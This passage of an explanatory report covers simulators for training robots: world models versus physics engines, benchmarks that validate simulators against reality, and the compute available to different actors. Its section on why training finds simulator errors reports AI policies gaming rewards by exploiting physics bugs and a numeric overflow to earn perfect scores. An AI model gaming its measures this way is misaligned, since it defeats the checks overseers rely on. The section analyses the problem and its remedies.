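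At the same image size, GS-Playground produces about 900 times as many images per second as DreamDojo, and on a cheaper GPU. Most of that advantage comes from running 2,048 copies at once. DreamDojo is only about four to six times slower than BiGym 2.0, which runs one copy. Generating several videos at once would probably improve DreamDojo's throughput, but its two-billion-parameter network already gives a GPU far more work per frame than a rigid-body engine does.

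A world model's computation depends on the size and length of the video, not on what it shows, so a video of a towel, a cable or a splash takes the same number of tokens as one of a wooden block. World models could therefore be useful for materials that engines simulate slowly or not at all, but they are a poor replacement for engines that train walking robots. At DreamDojo's speed, a billion frames would take one H100 about three years, or 1,000 of them about a day.

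The other main attraction of a world model is that it can start from a photograph of a kitchen, without a physical description of everything in it. But it gives the designer less control over what happens next. In a physics engine, a designer can set the friction to 0.3, apply an exact torque to one joint, and restore the same state a thousand times. A world model usually takes images, text and actions as input, with no setting for friction. Domain randomization is therefore difficult, although the model's random predictions provide some uncontrolled variety.

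Rewards are also harder to compute. An engine can count the particles of water in the mug, but a generated video contains only pixels, so a person or another network has to judge whether the pour succeeded. Gao and colleagues had people score their fruit-packing videos and used a trained network to choose between movements. In reinforcement learning, a policy could exploit mistakes in the judging network as well as in the world model. DreamDojo also generates only one camera view, while many of the best robot policies use several, and it doesn't simulate touch.

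### Combining engines and learned models

Developers can have the engine compute the motion and the network supply the appearance. Cosmos 3 can turn a control video, such as one showing only depth or the outlines of objects, into realistic colour video. An engine can produce exact depth images, and it still provides the positions and rewards. NVIDIA used an earlier model of this kind, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, to vary the appearance of simulated road collisions from CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA supplied the cars' positions, so the program could label which cars had collided.

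Engines can also generate training data for world models. NVIDIA added synthetic video of robots, driving, warehouses and physical interactions to the training data for Cosmos 3. Engines can supply the failures and odd movements that expert recordings lack, at very little cost per clip. But the world model may also reproduce the engine's errors. If a mug slips too easily in the engine, it will probably do so in the generated video.

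*World Models* suggests building physical constraints into the network or basing the video on a three-dimensional scene. Storing the scene would keep objects from vanishing, because a pear behind the robot's arm would still have a position. But a program would have to identify each object and decide how it can move, which is some of the work that world models avoid.

The most practical simulator for pouring may combine a rigid-body engine for the arm and the mug, a surrogate for the water, and a generative model for the camera images. The engine would track the objects, and developers could check the surrogate against a full fluid simulation. Errors in the images would matter less because they would not change where the water goes.

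## How simulators are checked against reality

A simulator could produce a convincing scene of liquid being poured and still be wrong, so its developers have to test it. Engineers use verification to check that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation to check that its results match reality.

A ball on a slope shows the difference. According to the laws of mechanics, a solid ball that rolls down a 20° slope without slipping accelerates at

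(5/7) g sin 20° = 2.4 metres per second squared

Suppose an engine's equations predict that a ball on wood will accelerate at 2.4. If the engine gives 2.1, the code has a bug or the time step is too long, and the developer can find this out without a real ball. If the engine gives 2.4 but a real ball accelerates at 2.1, the engine solves its equations correctly, but they leave something out, such as the resistance of the wood.

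Few scenes have an exact solution to compare the simulator's output with. For the rest, developers can halve the time step and see whether the result changes, or check that a swinging pendulum never gains energy. A simulator that passes these checks may still get friction wrong.

Researchers can validate a training simulator with three tests. A motion test compares simulated movements with measured ones. A ranking test checks whether policies keep the same order of performance in simulation and in reality. A transfer test trains a policy in the simulator and runs it on a real machine, as researchers did with ANYmal and the Rubik's cube hand. Transfer is the most direct test of usefulness, but it reveals less about the simulator itself. Domain randomization can help a policy succeed despite inaccurate physics, and a failure doesn't show whether the physics, the images or the reward caused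 it.

### A ball and 27 cubes

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran a motion test on seven simulators, using one consumer GPU. In the test, a steel ball rolls about 25 centimetres down a wooden slope and hits a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. The researchers measured the objects' sizes, masses, friction and bounciness, and used these values in the simulators. They recorded the position of every cube five seconds after the start, in 16 real trials and in 16 simulated copies with identical starting states.

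Small differences in the impact grow quickly, so no simulator could match each cube to a particular real one. The team instead compared the overall patterns using the earth mover's distance, named after the work of reshaping one heap of earth into another. The 16 trials and 16 copies each give 432 cube positions. The program pairs every simulated position with a different real one, choosing the pairs that give the smallest average distance:

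EMD = min (1/n) Σ ‖x_sim,i − x_real,π(i)‖

The minimum is over all pairings π, and n is 432. The test ignores height. Suppose two real cubes stop 10 and 20 centimetres from the slope, and two simulated ones stop at 12 and 21. Pairing 12 with 10 and 21 with 20 gives an average difference of 1.5 centimetres. The other pairing gives 9.5, so the earth mover's distance is 1.5.

The team repeated each simulation ten times. The table gives the average distance between the simulated and real cubes, between copies in one run, and between whole runs.

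| Simulator | From the real cubes (cm) | Between copies (cm) | Between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 2.52 | 4.76 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 3.38 | 0 | 1.39 |
| MJX | 3.97 | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.23 | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Genesis | 4.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 5.40 | 4.21 | 0 |
| Madrona | 211.60 | 32.53 | 11.47 |

The paper names ManiSkill and MJX as the most accurate, but in its figures MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training tasks that uses MuJoCo's physics, was more accurate than MJX. Madrona, an engine built to run huge numbers of simple worlds, had an error of more than three times the width of the board. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friction too weak to stop the cubes.

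The other six simulators missed by about one to three cube widths. These errors are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how much sets of 16 real trials would differ from each other. If two real sets typically differed by 2 centimetres, ManiSkill's result would be close to the best possible.

The measure also favours simulators whose copies differ from one another, because real cubes scatter differently in each trial. All 16 copies in MJX or Genesis give the same result, so those simulators can't reproduce the scatter even if their single result is typical. ManiSkill's copies differ because of rounding errors, which may account for part of its lead. But Isaac Lab did much worse than ManiSkill, even though it uses the same physics engine, PhysX, and its copies vary almost as much. The settings may have mattered as much as the engine.

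Differences between runs make a simulator harder to tune. The team fixed the random seeds and turned off all deliberate variation, so only the order of the GPU's calculations could change. If a developer changes the friction in MuJoCo Warp and the cubes end up 2 centimetres from where they did before, the shift may come entirely from the order of calculations. In MJX or Genesis, a shift of that size would almost certainly come from the new friction setting.

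Zhang and colleagues also measured speed without rendering, using time steps of 10 milliseconds and as many copies as each simulator could run. They tested two scenes, one with 27 cubes falling onto the ground and one with a robot arm moving randomly.

| Simulator | Copies (cubes) | Steps per second (cubes) | Memory in GB (cubes) | Copies (arm) | Steps per second (arm) | Memory in GB (arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
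| Genesis | 2,048 | 22,000 | 7.8 | 131,072 | 11,124,000 | 6.4 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 2,048 | 166,000 | 5.9 | 524,288 | 3,541,000 | 9.8 |
| MJX | 512 | 5,300 | 10.6 | 524,288 | 1,905,000 | 10.6 |
| Isaac Lab | 4,096 | 472,000 | 3.3 | 32,768 | 1,851,000 | 8.1 |
| ManiSkill | 4,096 | 74,000 | 8.3 | 32,768 | 149,000 | 8.3 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 256 | 30 | 8.9 | 131,072 | 135,000 | 10.3 |
| Madrona | 262,144 | 481,000 | 9.5 | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

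Genesis was six times faster than Isaac Lab at simulating the arm but 21 times slower at simulating the cubes, which touch in many more places. Its speed with a moving arm is about a quarter of the 43 million steps per second that its developers once advertised for a motionless arm, though the two speeds were measured on different GPUs. The two simulators that matched reality most closely were also the slowest with the arm.

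These rankings come from tests on one computer, and the comparison with reality covers only one scene. The researchers describe their friction and bounciness values as approximate, so better measurements might change the order of the six closest simulators. The benchmark doesn't test liquids, soft objects or camera images.

### Ranking policies correctly

A developer choosing between policies may not need exact motion, as long as the best policy in the simulator is also the best in reality. Two measures of this are now common. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely simulated success rates S follow real ones R along a straight line:

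r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

R̄ and S̄ are averages over all the policies. A value of 1 is a perfect straight-line match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. Each policy's score is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there is no such policy. MMRV is the average of these scores, so lower is better.

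Suppose two simulators evaluate four policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Simulator X reverses only the order of B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points. The largest rank violation is 0.10 for B and for C and zero for the others, so MMRV is 0.05, and r is 0.93. Simulator Y ranks A below both B and C. The largest violation is 0.30 for A and for C and 0.20 for B, so MMRV is 0.20, and r falls to 0.54. A developer using Y would choose B, whose real success rate is 20 points lower than A's.

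X underestimates success by an average of 17.5 points, but neither measure penalizes this, so a simulator can rank policies well and still have a large sim-to-real gap. The value of r also depends on which policies the researchers include. Excluding D, which is easy to identify as the worst policy, lowers X's r from 0.93 to 0.79.

Small samples also make r unreliable. With four policies, unrelated scores would produce an r of at least 0.93 about 4% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, therefore combines four methods and four tasks into 16 points. This makes r steadier, but if some tasks are easy in both simulation and reality and others are hard in both, r can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods badly.

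The success rates are also uncertain. NVIDIA calculates that 90% success in 70 trials is consistent with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the range narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

### Results from SIMPLER to video models

Li and colleagues used these measures to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two common robots. They ran about 1,500 trials with policies trained on recordings of real robots. To make the simulation look like the real scenes, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the robot and furniture. For six policies on one of the robots, r averaged 0.92 and MMRV averaged 0.06. A method that takes less work, measuring how well a policy predicts the actions in recordings left out of its training, had an r of only 0.31.

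Appearance had a large effect on some policies. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded 29% of the time with a better-matched version. In simulation, another policy, RT-1-X, seemed less sensitive to such changes, and the researchers confirmed this by covering the real arm in gift wrap.

SIMPLER has been less reliable for newer policies. For example, *AutoEval* (2025), a study of automated testing on real robots, reports that in SIMPLER a policy called Open-π₀ usually failed to put an eggplant in a sink, but in reality it often succeeded.

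*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger comparison. VLA models are policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers tested five of them on nine tasks in three simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. They varied the lighting and image quality, object positions, instruction wording, and the objects themselves. The table gives r for each kind of change.

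| Simulator | Appearance | Position | Wording | New objects | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |

REALM was also the only one of the three to show that new objects caused the most trouble, as they did in reality. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects caused the most trouble, so a developer who relied on it might fix the wrong weakness. The real rankings are uncertain, however, because each combination of policy, task and change had only five real trials, or about 45 per policy for each kind of change. With so few trials, two equally good policies could easily differ by 10 points by chance.

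Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), who developed *REALM*, had already compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Real and simulated results correlated strongly under every kind of change, with less than a 0.1% probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they adjusted 14 parameters for friction and inertia in its joints, using recordings of just three movements.

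With the method in *POLARIS*, building a matching simulated scene now takes a few minutes of video and less than 20 minutes of human effort. Jain, Zhang and colleagues tested five policies in six scenes, using 600 real trials and more than 93,000 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real success rates (r) averaged 0.83, and it stayed at 0.76 or higher when they randomly varied friction and mass by up to 20%. By contrast, nearly all the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time in LIBERO, a popular older benchmark, although some were far better than others in reality.

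Simulated results in POLARIS and REALM correlated better with real ones when the policies first trained briefly on simulated demonstrations, which helped them adapt to the artificial images. In REALM, average r rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' simulated weaknesses resembled their real ones less than with no extra training. The extra training also means that the simulator evaluates a slightly different policy from the one on the real robot.

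Video models can also rank policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes. For the best version, it correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance most, a new background less, and extra toys on the table least. Across these changes, r was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06.

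Veo's predicted success rates were too low, whereas DreamDojo's were often too high. Each Veo episode lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether the robot in the video had succeeded. Veo had difficulty with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared as the gripper touched another.

Other video models have had mixed results. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports a correlation (r) of 0.95 for eight policies, based on more than 16,000 human ratings, but Runway was testing its own model. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an open video model, and found an MMRV of 0.23. Its videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched something.

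The policies in these ranking tests learned almost entirely from real robots, so they had little or no opportunity to learn a simulator's mistakes. A good ranking score is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is suitable for training.

### Why training finds the errors

Training favours policies that the simulator overrates, even when its errors are random. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed 60% of the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, typically 2 percentage points. The errors average out to about zero, but the policy with the best simulated score will usually look about 6.5 points better than it is. With a million policies, the expected overestimate is nearly 10 points. A bug can cause a much larger overestimate, because it may give an enormous reward for something impossible in reality.

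Kadian, Truong and colleagues measured this effect for robots that navigate buildings in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, the simulator let it slide along the surface. Policies learned to use this as a shortcut, but a real robot gets stuck. The correlation between simulated and real success rose from 0.18 to 0.84 after the team turned off sliding and adjusted the simulated noise. The original simulator was therefore of little use for choosing a policy, even though its scenes came from scans of real buildings.

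Similar problems appeared decades earlier in artificial evolution. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims warned that simulated animals would exploit any bug that gave them free energy, including rounding errors. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a program was supposed to evolve a gentle way to stop landing aircraft with a cable. Some solutions pulled so hard that the force value overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. They got perfect scores, but the force would have destroyed a real aircraft.

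The simplest remedy is to fix the bug, but someone has to notice it first. Watching videos of the highest-scoring episodes often reveals it, because a robot that exploits bad physics tends to move strangely. Developers can also end an episode without reward when objects overlap too much, a motor exceeds its real limits, or the total energy rises without a cause. Varying the time step and contact stiffness during training helps prevent exploits that depend on exact values of these settings.

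Another check is to run the trained policy in a different engine. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024), a training framework by Gu, Wang and Chen, trains walking policies in Isaac Gym and tests them in MuJoCo before anyone runs them on a real robot. This catches behaviors that work in only one engine, but not errors that both engines share, such as treating a rubber foot as rigid.

The most reliable remedy is to measure what the trained policy does on the real machine, correct the simulator and train again. Measurements taken before training are less useful because the trained policy may move the machine in ways they didn't capture, as ANYmal's policies did. Each round of training may also lead the policy into situations that nobody has measured, so a successful validation of one policy doesn't cover the next.

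### Flight simulators and automated vehicles

For decades, aviation regulators have approved simulators for training people. In the United States, federal rules divide full flight simulators into levels A to D. An operator must show that the simulator reproduces recordings from real flights within set tolerances. For a normal take-off, for example, the airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the recording and the nose angle within 1.5 degrees. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge how it handles, and the operator has to repeat the measurements regularly. An experienced pilot can qualify on a new type of airliner entirely in a level D simulator.

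An approval covers one type of aircraft and specified tasks. For a long time, the rules didn't require simulators to reproduce a full stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. In 2009, an airliner captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, and the plane crashed, killing 50 people. Congress then ordered airlines to provide stall training, and in 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration extended its simulator rules to cover that training.

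Measurements of airliners in deep stalls are scarce because the test flights are dangerous. The 2016 rules therefore accept models that rely partly on wind-tunnel data and calculations, and require pilots with relevant experience to assess them. When pilots train to recover from extreme positions, the instructor's screen must show when the simulated aircraft leaves the range that the data support. A similar warning would be useful in reinforcement learning, where a policy can leave the validated range thousands of times an hour without anyone noticing.

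The rules for automated vehicles rely less on fixed tolerances. Under a 2022 European Union regulation, manufacturers can use simulation as evidence that an automated vehicle is safe if they show that their simulation tools are credible. They have to explain how they manage the models and data, verify the software, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. United Nations guidelines combine simulation with track tests, public-road driving, audits and monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale.

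Medical device developers use a standard called V&V 40, which requires more evidence when a decision depends heavily on a simulation or when an error could cause serious harm. By that reasoning, a simulator needs only modest validation if it trains a robot that engineers will then test behind a safety fence, but far more if it provides the main evidence that the robot is safe around children.

### Validation needs the data that simulation was meant to replace

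All these methods require real measurements from the conditions in which people will use the results. These are easiest to get where simulation is least needed, as in an experiment that rolls a ball into a stack of cubes 16 times. Simulation is most attractive for events that are dangerous, rare, slow or unprecedented, which are hard to measure for the same reasons. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* makes this point about robot safety, where tests on real hardware are often "simply infeasible."

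Checking a simulator's predictions about rare accidents takes many real tests. If a robot completes n tasks without an accident, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a prediction of less than one accident in 10,000 tasks would therefore take about 30,000 real tasks without an accident, and those tasks would establish that limit without the simulator.

Simulation can still make a limited number of real tests more informative. Sedlacek and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. The basic idea is to run n trials from the same starting positions in both settings and use the differences to correct the simulated average:

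estimated real success = S̄ + (1/n) Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)

Here S̄ is the average over all the simulated trials, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the real and simulated results of pair i, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the true success rate is 70% and there are 100 pairs. If the real and simulated results match in 90 pairs, the estimate is about as precise as one from 210 real trials. If they match in only 70, it is less precise than an estimate from the 100 real trials alone. The pairs must also come from the conditions that matter, since a hundred trials with dry mugs can't correct a simulator's predictions about wet ones.

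Developers can also validate parts of a simulator separately. They can measure a tyre's grip on ice and a car's mass and braking force, then use the laws of motion to predict an emergency stop that nobody has tested. This works best when reliable laws connect the parts. It is much less useful for predicting how a frightened pedestrian will react, or for a video model that has no separate parts to measure.

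A simulator can also help developers choose which real tests to run. The Veo model predicted that a robot told to close a laptop would close it with scissors still on the keyboard, and that another instruction would lead it to touch a person's hand. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. This is a good use of a flawed simulator, because a false alarm leads only to one small unnecessary experiment. However, the simulator can't show that a robot is safe, because some real accidents may involve events it never generates.

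## Which actors can afford which simulators

Even a well-validated simulator is useful for training only if someone can afford to run it many times. The table compares four actors, with one example of each. The last column gives the most detailed simulator that each actor could run for a billion control steps of 20 milliseconds, or 20 million simulated seconds, within a year. The standard for the cell model is a million cell divisions, because it has no control steps.

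| Actor | 16-bit FLOP/s | 64-bit FLOP/s | FLOP per year | Most detailed simulator for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with one gaming GPU (RTX 4090) | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10²¹ | Rigid objects with photorealistic images (28 hours) |
| University group (four H100s) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²² | Video world model such as DreamDojo (8 weeks) |
| National supercomputing centre (JUPITER) | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²⁶ | Fully resolved water stirred in a glass (16 days) |
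| Leading AI company (OpenAI) | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ | Dividing minimal cell (1 week) |

The yearly budgets assume that each machine runs all year at 40% of its 16-bit peak. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses the same percentage for AI training runs, and its data put NVIDIA's H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The times in the last column are based on scaled-up speeds of the simulators described earlier, and they cover simulation but not learning.

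The university row is based on *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), a study of humanoid training at the Technical University of Darmstadt that used up to four H100s. The row is an example rather than an average. Bohlinger and Peters also had time on public supercomputers in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Sweden, and many groups have less computing power. The JUPITER row uses the 20,480 chips that Klocke and colleagues used for their Earth model, and its 64-bit speed comes from *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

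The company row is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's growth, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Only about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest served users.

The widest gap, a factor of 5,000, is between the university group and the national centre. A group can apply for temporary use of the centre's machine, but must share it with every other project. With that access, the group can simulate water by solving the equations of fluid flow instead of relying on a video model to imitate it.

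### Why headline speeds are not comparable

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, and a 16-bit number about 3. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision because training is noisy, but many scientific programs don't. Suppose a molecular dynamics program stores an atom's position as 100 nanometres from the edge of its box, and the atom moves 0.0005 nanometres in one femtosecond. In the standard 16-bit format, the next number after 100 is 100.0625, so the program rounds the new position back to 100 and the atom never moves. With 32 bits, the spacing is less than 0.00001 nanometres, and with 64 bits it is about 10⁻¹⁴ nanometres.

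The choice of precision therefore depends on the task. Robot physics engines that run on GPUs mostly use 32-bit numbers. Molecular dynamics programs often compute forces in 32 bits but add them up in a format with more bits. Programs that subtract nearly equal numbers, or add up small changes over millions of steps, often need 64 bits throughout.

One machine can therefore have several speeds. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that ran the rocket scaling test, has a theoretical 16-bit peak of about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, based on the comparison in Pilz and colleagues. It reached 1.7 × 10¹⁹ on a test that mixes precisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. On Linpack, the 64-bit test that decides the world ranking, it reaches 1.8 × 10¹⁸. TOP500 (2026), the organization that publishes the ranking, also reports results for HPCG, a test that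 spends most of its time moving data, as many scientific codes do. El Capitan reaches 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on HPCG, about 2,500 times less than its 16-bit peak.

The machines' ranking also changes with the test. China's LineShine, which has no GPUs, took first place on Linpack in June 2026 but came fourth on the mixed-precision test.

Chipmakers are widening this difference. NVIDIA's B200 can multiply 64-bit matrices at 40 trillion FLOP/s, but its successor for AI work, the B300, reaches only 1.3 trillion, according to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). This is why OpenAI's row gives a range. Its 1.74 million H100-equivalents would have 60 times JUPITER's 64-bit speed if they were all H100s, but only about the same 64-bit speed as JUPITER if they were all B300s, even though their 16-bit speed is 85 times higher than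 JUPITER's.

Emulating 64-bit arithmetic could recover some of the loss. The Ozaki scheme splits each matrix of 64-bit numbers into several matrices of shorter numbers, multiplies those on the chip's fastest units, and combines the results. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that this makes 64-bit hardware much less important than scientists believe, and notes that NVIDIA added such emulation to its standard matrix library in October 2025.

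Świrydowicz and colleagues tested the idea and found a narrower use. On the B200, the 8-bit version beat ordinary 64-bit arithmetic only for matrices with at least about 4,096 rows and columns. In their largest case, it needed 100 to 120 gigabytes of memory instead of 37.5. It also became inaccurate when the entries of a matrix differed enormously in size, a case that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic handled well. They estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing consists of multiplying matrices large and dense enough to benefit.

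The team works at AMD, which competes with NVIDIA, so it has a reason to stress this weakness. But its figures also reflect poorly on AMD, whose 64-bit throughput falls from 78.6 trillion FLOP/s on the MI355X chip to 5 trillion on the newer MI455X. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026), which proposes a new form of emulation, raises the same concern that 64-bit scientific computing will stop getting faster.

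The AMD team's objection looks sound for physical simulators. A fluid program updates each cell from its neighbours, and a molecular dynamics program adds up forces between nearby atoms. Neither consists mainly of the large matrix multiplications used in neural networks, so an AI company's chips suit surrogates and world models far better than the slow simulations that would supply a surrogate's training data. Wilfong and colleagues showed with their rocket program that some codes can be rewritten to use lower-precision numbers, but someone has to check each rewritten code for errors.

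### What has changed since about 2015

Ten years ago, large-scale training of simulated robots meant running copies of the simulation on many CPUs. *Isaac Lab* notes that the clusters this required were costly and not widely available. OpenAI still used 920 such machines to train its robot hand in 2019, although the ETH team trained ANYmal on one personal computer that year. Simulators that run entirely on a GPU then made it normal to train with little hardware.

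*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* used one RTX 4090 to train humanoids to walk on rough ground and under repeated pushes. A person with that card could train such a policy in 15 minutes. The same work used four larger GPUs to train humanoids to dance and lift boxes. A real robot then completed a dance of more than two minutes.

Bohlinger and Peters reduced the time again. Their method, XSoma, learns a small model of the robot's dynamics during training and practises mostly inside it, because the model runs about 65 times faster than MuJoCo Warp on an H100. The program computes the rewards and ground height exactly, so the model only has to predict how the robot moves. XSoma reached a set walking standard in 2.5 minutes on one H100 and 46 seconds on four. FastSAC, one of the methods behind the 15-minute result, took 3.8 times as long on one H100 and needed eight times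 as many simulation steps. These times exclude start-up, which can take up to three minutes. Nobody has yet run the policies on a real robot.

Much of this progress came from software. A more expensive chip doesn't always help much. BlinkMimic, an earlier method of the same kind, runs barely faster on an H100 than on an RTX 4090, because its calculations form a long chain of small operations that must run one after another. For walking on ordinary ground, the first row of the table is now nearly as good as the others.

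The largest AI supercomputers, by contrast, have shifted from government to company ownership. In 2019, the leading one was Summit, which belonged to the US government. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and was more than 50 times as fast. Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in their sample in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and the true company share may be higher because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

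The leading private machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. In early 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the 16-bit speed of Colossus. In November 2026, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, together had the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s (ITPro, *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, 2026), or nearly 50 El Capitans.

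Growth in public supercomputing has slowed. Tom's Hardware reports that the combined speed of the machines on the TOP500 list rose by only 4.4% between June and November 2026. The list had 27 new entries, the fewest in its history. It understates private computing because most cloud companies don't submit their machines (The Express Tribune, 2026).

### Running a simulator once, and a million times

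Supercomputing records usually describe a single run. For example, Frontier has simulated more than 466 billion atoms of water, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it. That much water would fill a cube less than two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A glass of water contains 50 trillion times as many atoms. The simulation was another scaling test, and an agent could not have practised in it.

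The rocket simulation on Alps took 16 hours. If an agent needed a million such runs to learn to steer a rocket with failed engines, Alps would take about 1,800 years to complete them. The team could use a coarser grid, a surrogate or far fewer runs, but the agent would then no longer be training on the simulation that set the record.

A national centre also divides its time among many projects. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, half of them reserved for a federal AI programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). A node has about eight GPUs, so the unreserved half is about 14 million GPU-hours, roughly what 1,600 GPUs would provide running all year.

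The minimal cell is a more realistic target. Thornburg and colleagues simulated 50 cell cycles with an allocation of 15,000 GPU-hours, or 300 per cycle. At that rate, a million cycles would take 300 million GPU-hours, which would cost $600 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. With chips as fast as theirs, the simulations would take about 8,600 years on four GPUs, 20 months on JUPITER, or a week on OpenAI's whole fleet.

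However, training that uses a week's worth of computing would take much longer than a week. One simulated division takes four to six days, and an agent normally improves only after it sees the results of a batch, so 100 batches of 10,000 divisions would take well over a year on any number of these chips. About 20,000 GPUs can run a whole batch at once, so OpenAI's other 1.7 million would be useful only for making the batches larger. The OpenAI row in the table is therefore generous. A hundred rounds is also very few for robotics, where the arm that learned to hammer a nail needed 60,000.

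More computing power doesn't necessarily lead to more runs, because scientists often use it to add detail. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) reports that a 2012 model of another small bacterium took about 10 hours to simulate one division. The 2026 model takes roughly ten times as long, on much better hardware, because it also tracks where the molecules are. That detail helps biologists understand the cell, but the long runs make the model poorly suited to an agent that has to learn by trial and error.

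### Projecting the growth

One second of the glass of water takes 2.5 × 10⁴³ FLOP when a program simulates every atom. The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is smaller by nearly 17 powers of ten. If computing grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to close such a gap is

years = log(target / 5 × 10²⁶) / log g

The table uses three annual growth rates from Pilz and colleagues. Compute in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the fastest 64-bit machine by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. The calculation assumes that each rate stays constant, that simulation methods don't improve, and that somebody would spend the world's largest training budget on this purpose alone.

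| Target | FLOP | Years at 5 times a year | Years at 2.5 times | Years at 1.45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million cell divisions | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A billion cell divisions | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| One second of a glass of water | 2.5 × 10⁴³ | 24 | 42 | 103 |
| 20 million seconds of a glass of water | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 34 | 60 | 149 |

Only the last row is relevant to training a robot to pour, because an agent would learn almost nothing from one second of water simulated at the atomic level, though chemists would find that extraordinary. Moving from one second to 20 million seconds adds 10 to 46 years.

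Simulating the cell looks easy partly because FLOP counts understate the hardware it needs. A million divisions use 25 times fewer operations than the largest training run, but they would occupy nearly as much hardware. The estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per division assumes that each GPU sustains 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, only 2% of an H100's 16-bit peak. At that speed, a million divisions take about 300 million GPU-hours, while a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of the peak takes about 350 million. Counting GPU-hours instead of FLOP moves the billion-division target from 2 to 4 years away at the fast rate, and from 4 to 7 at the middle rate.

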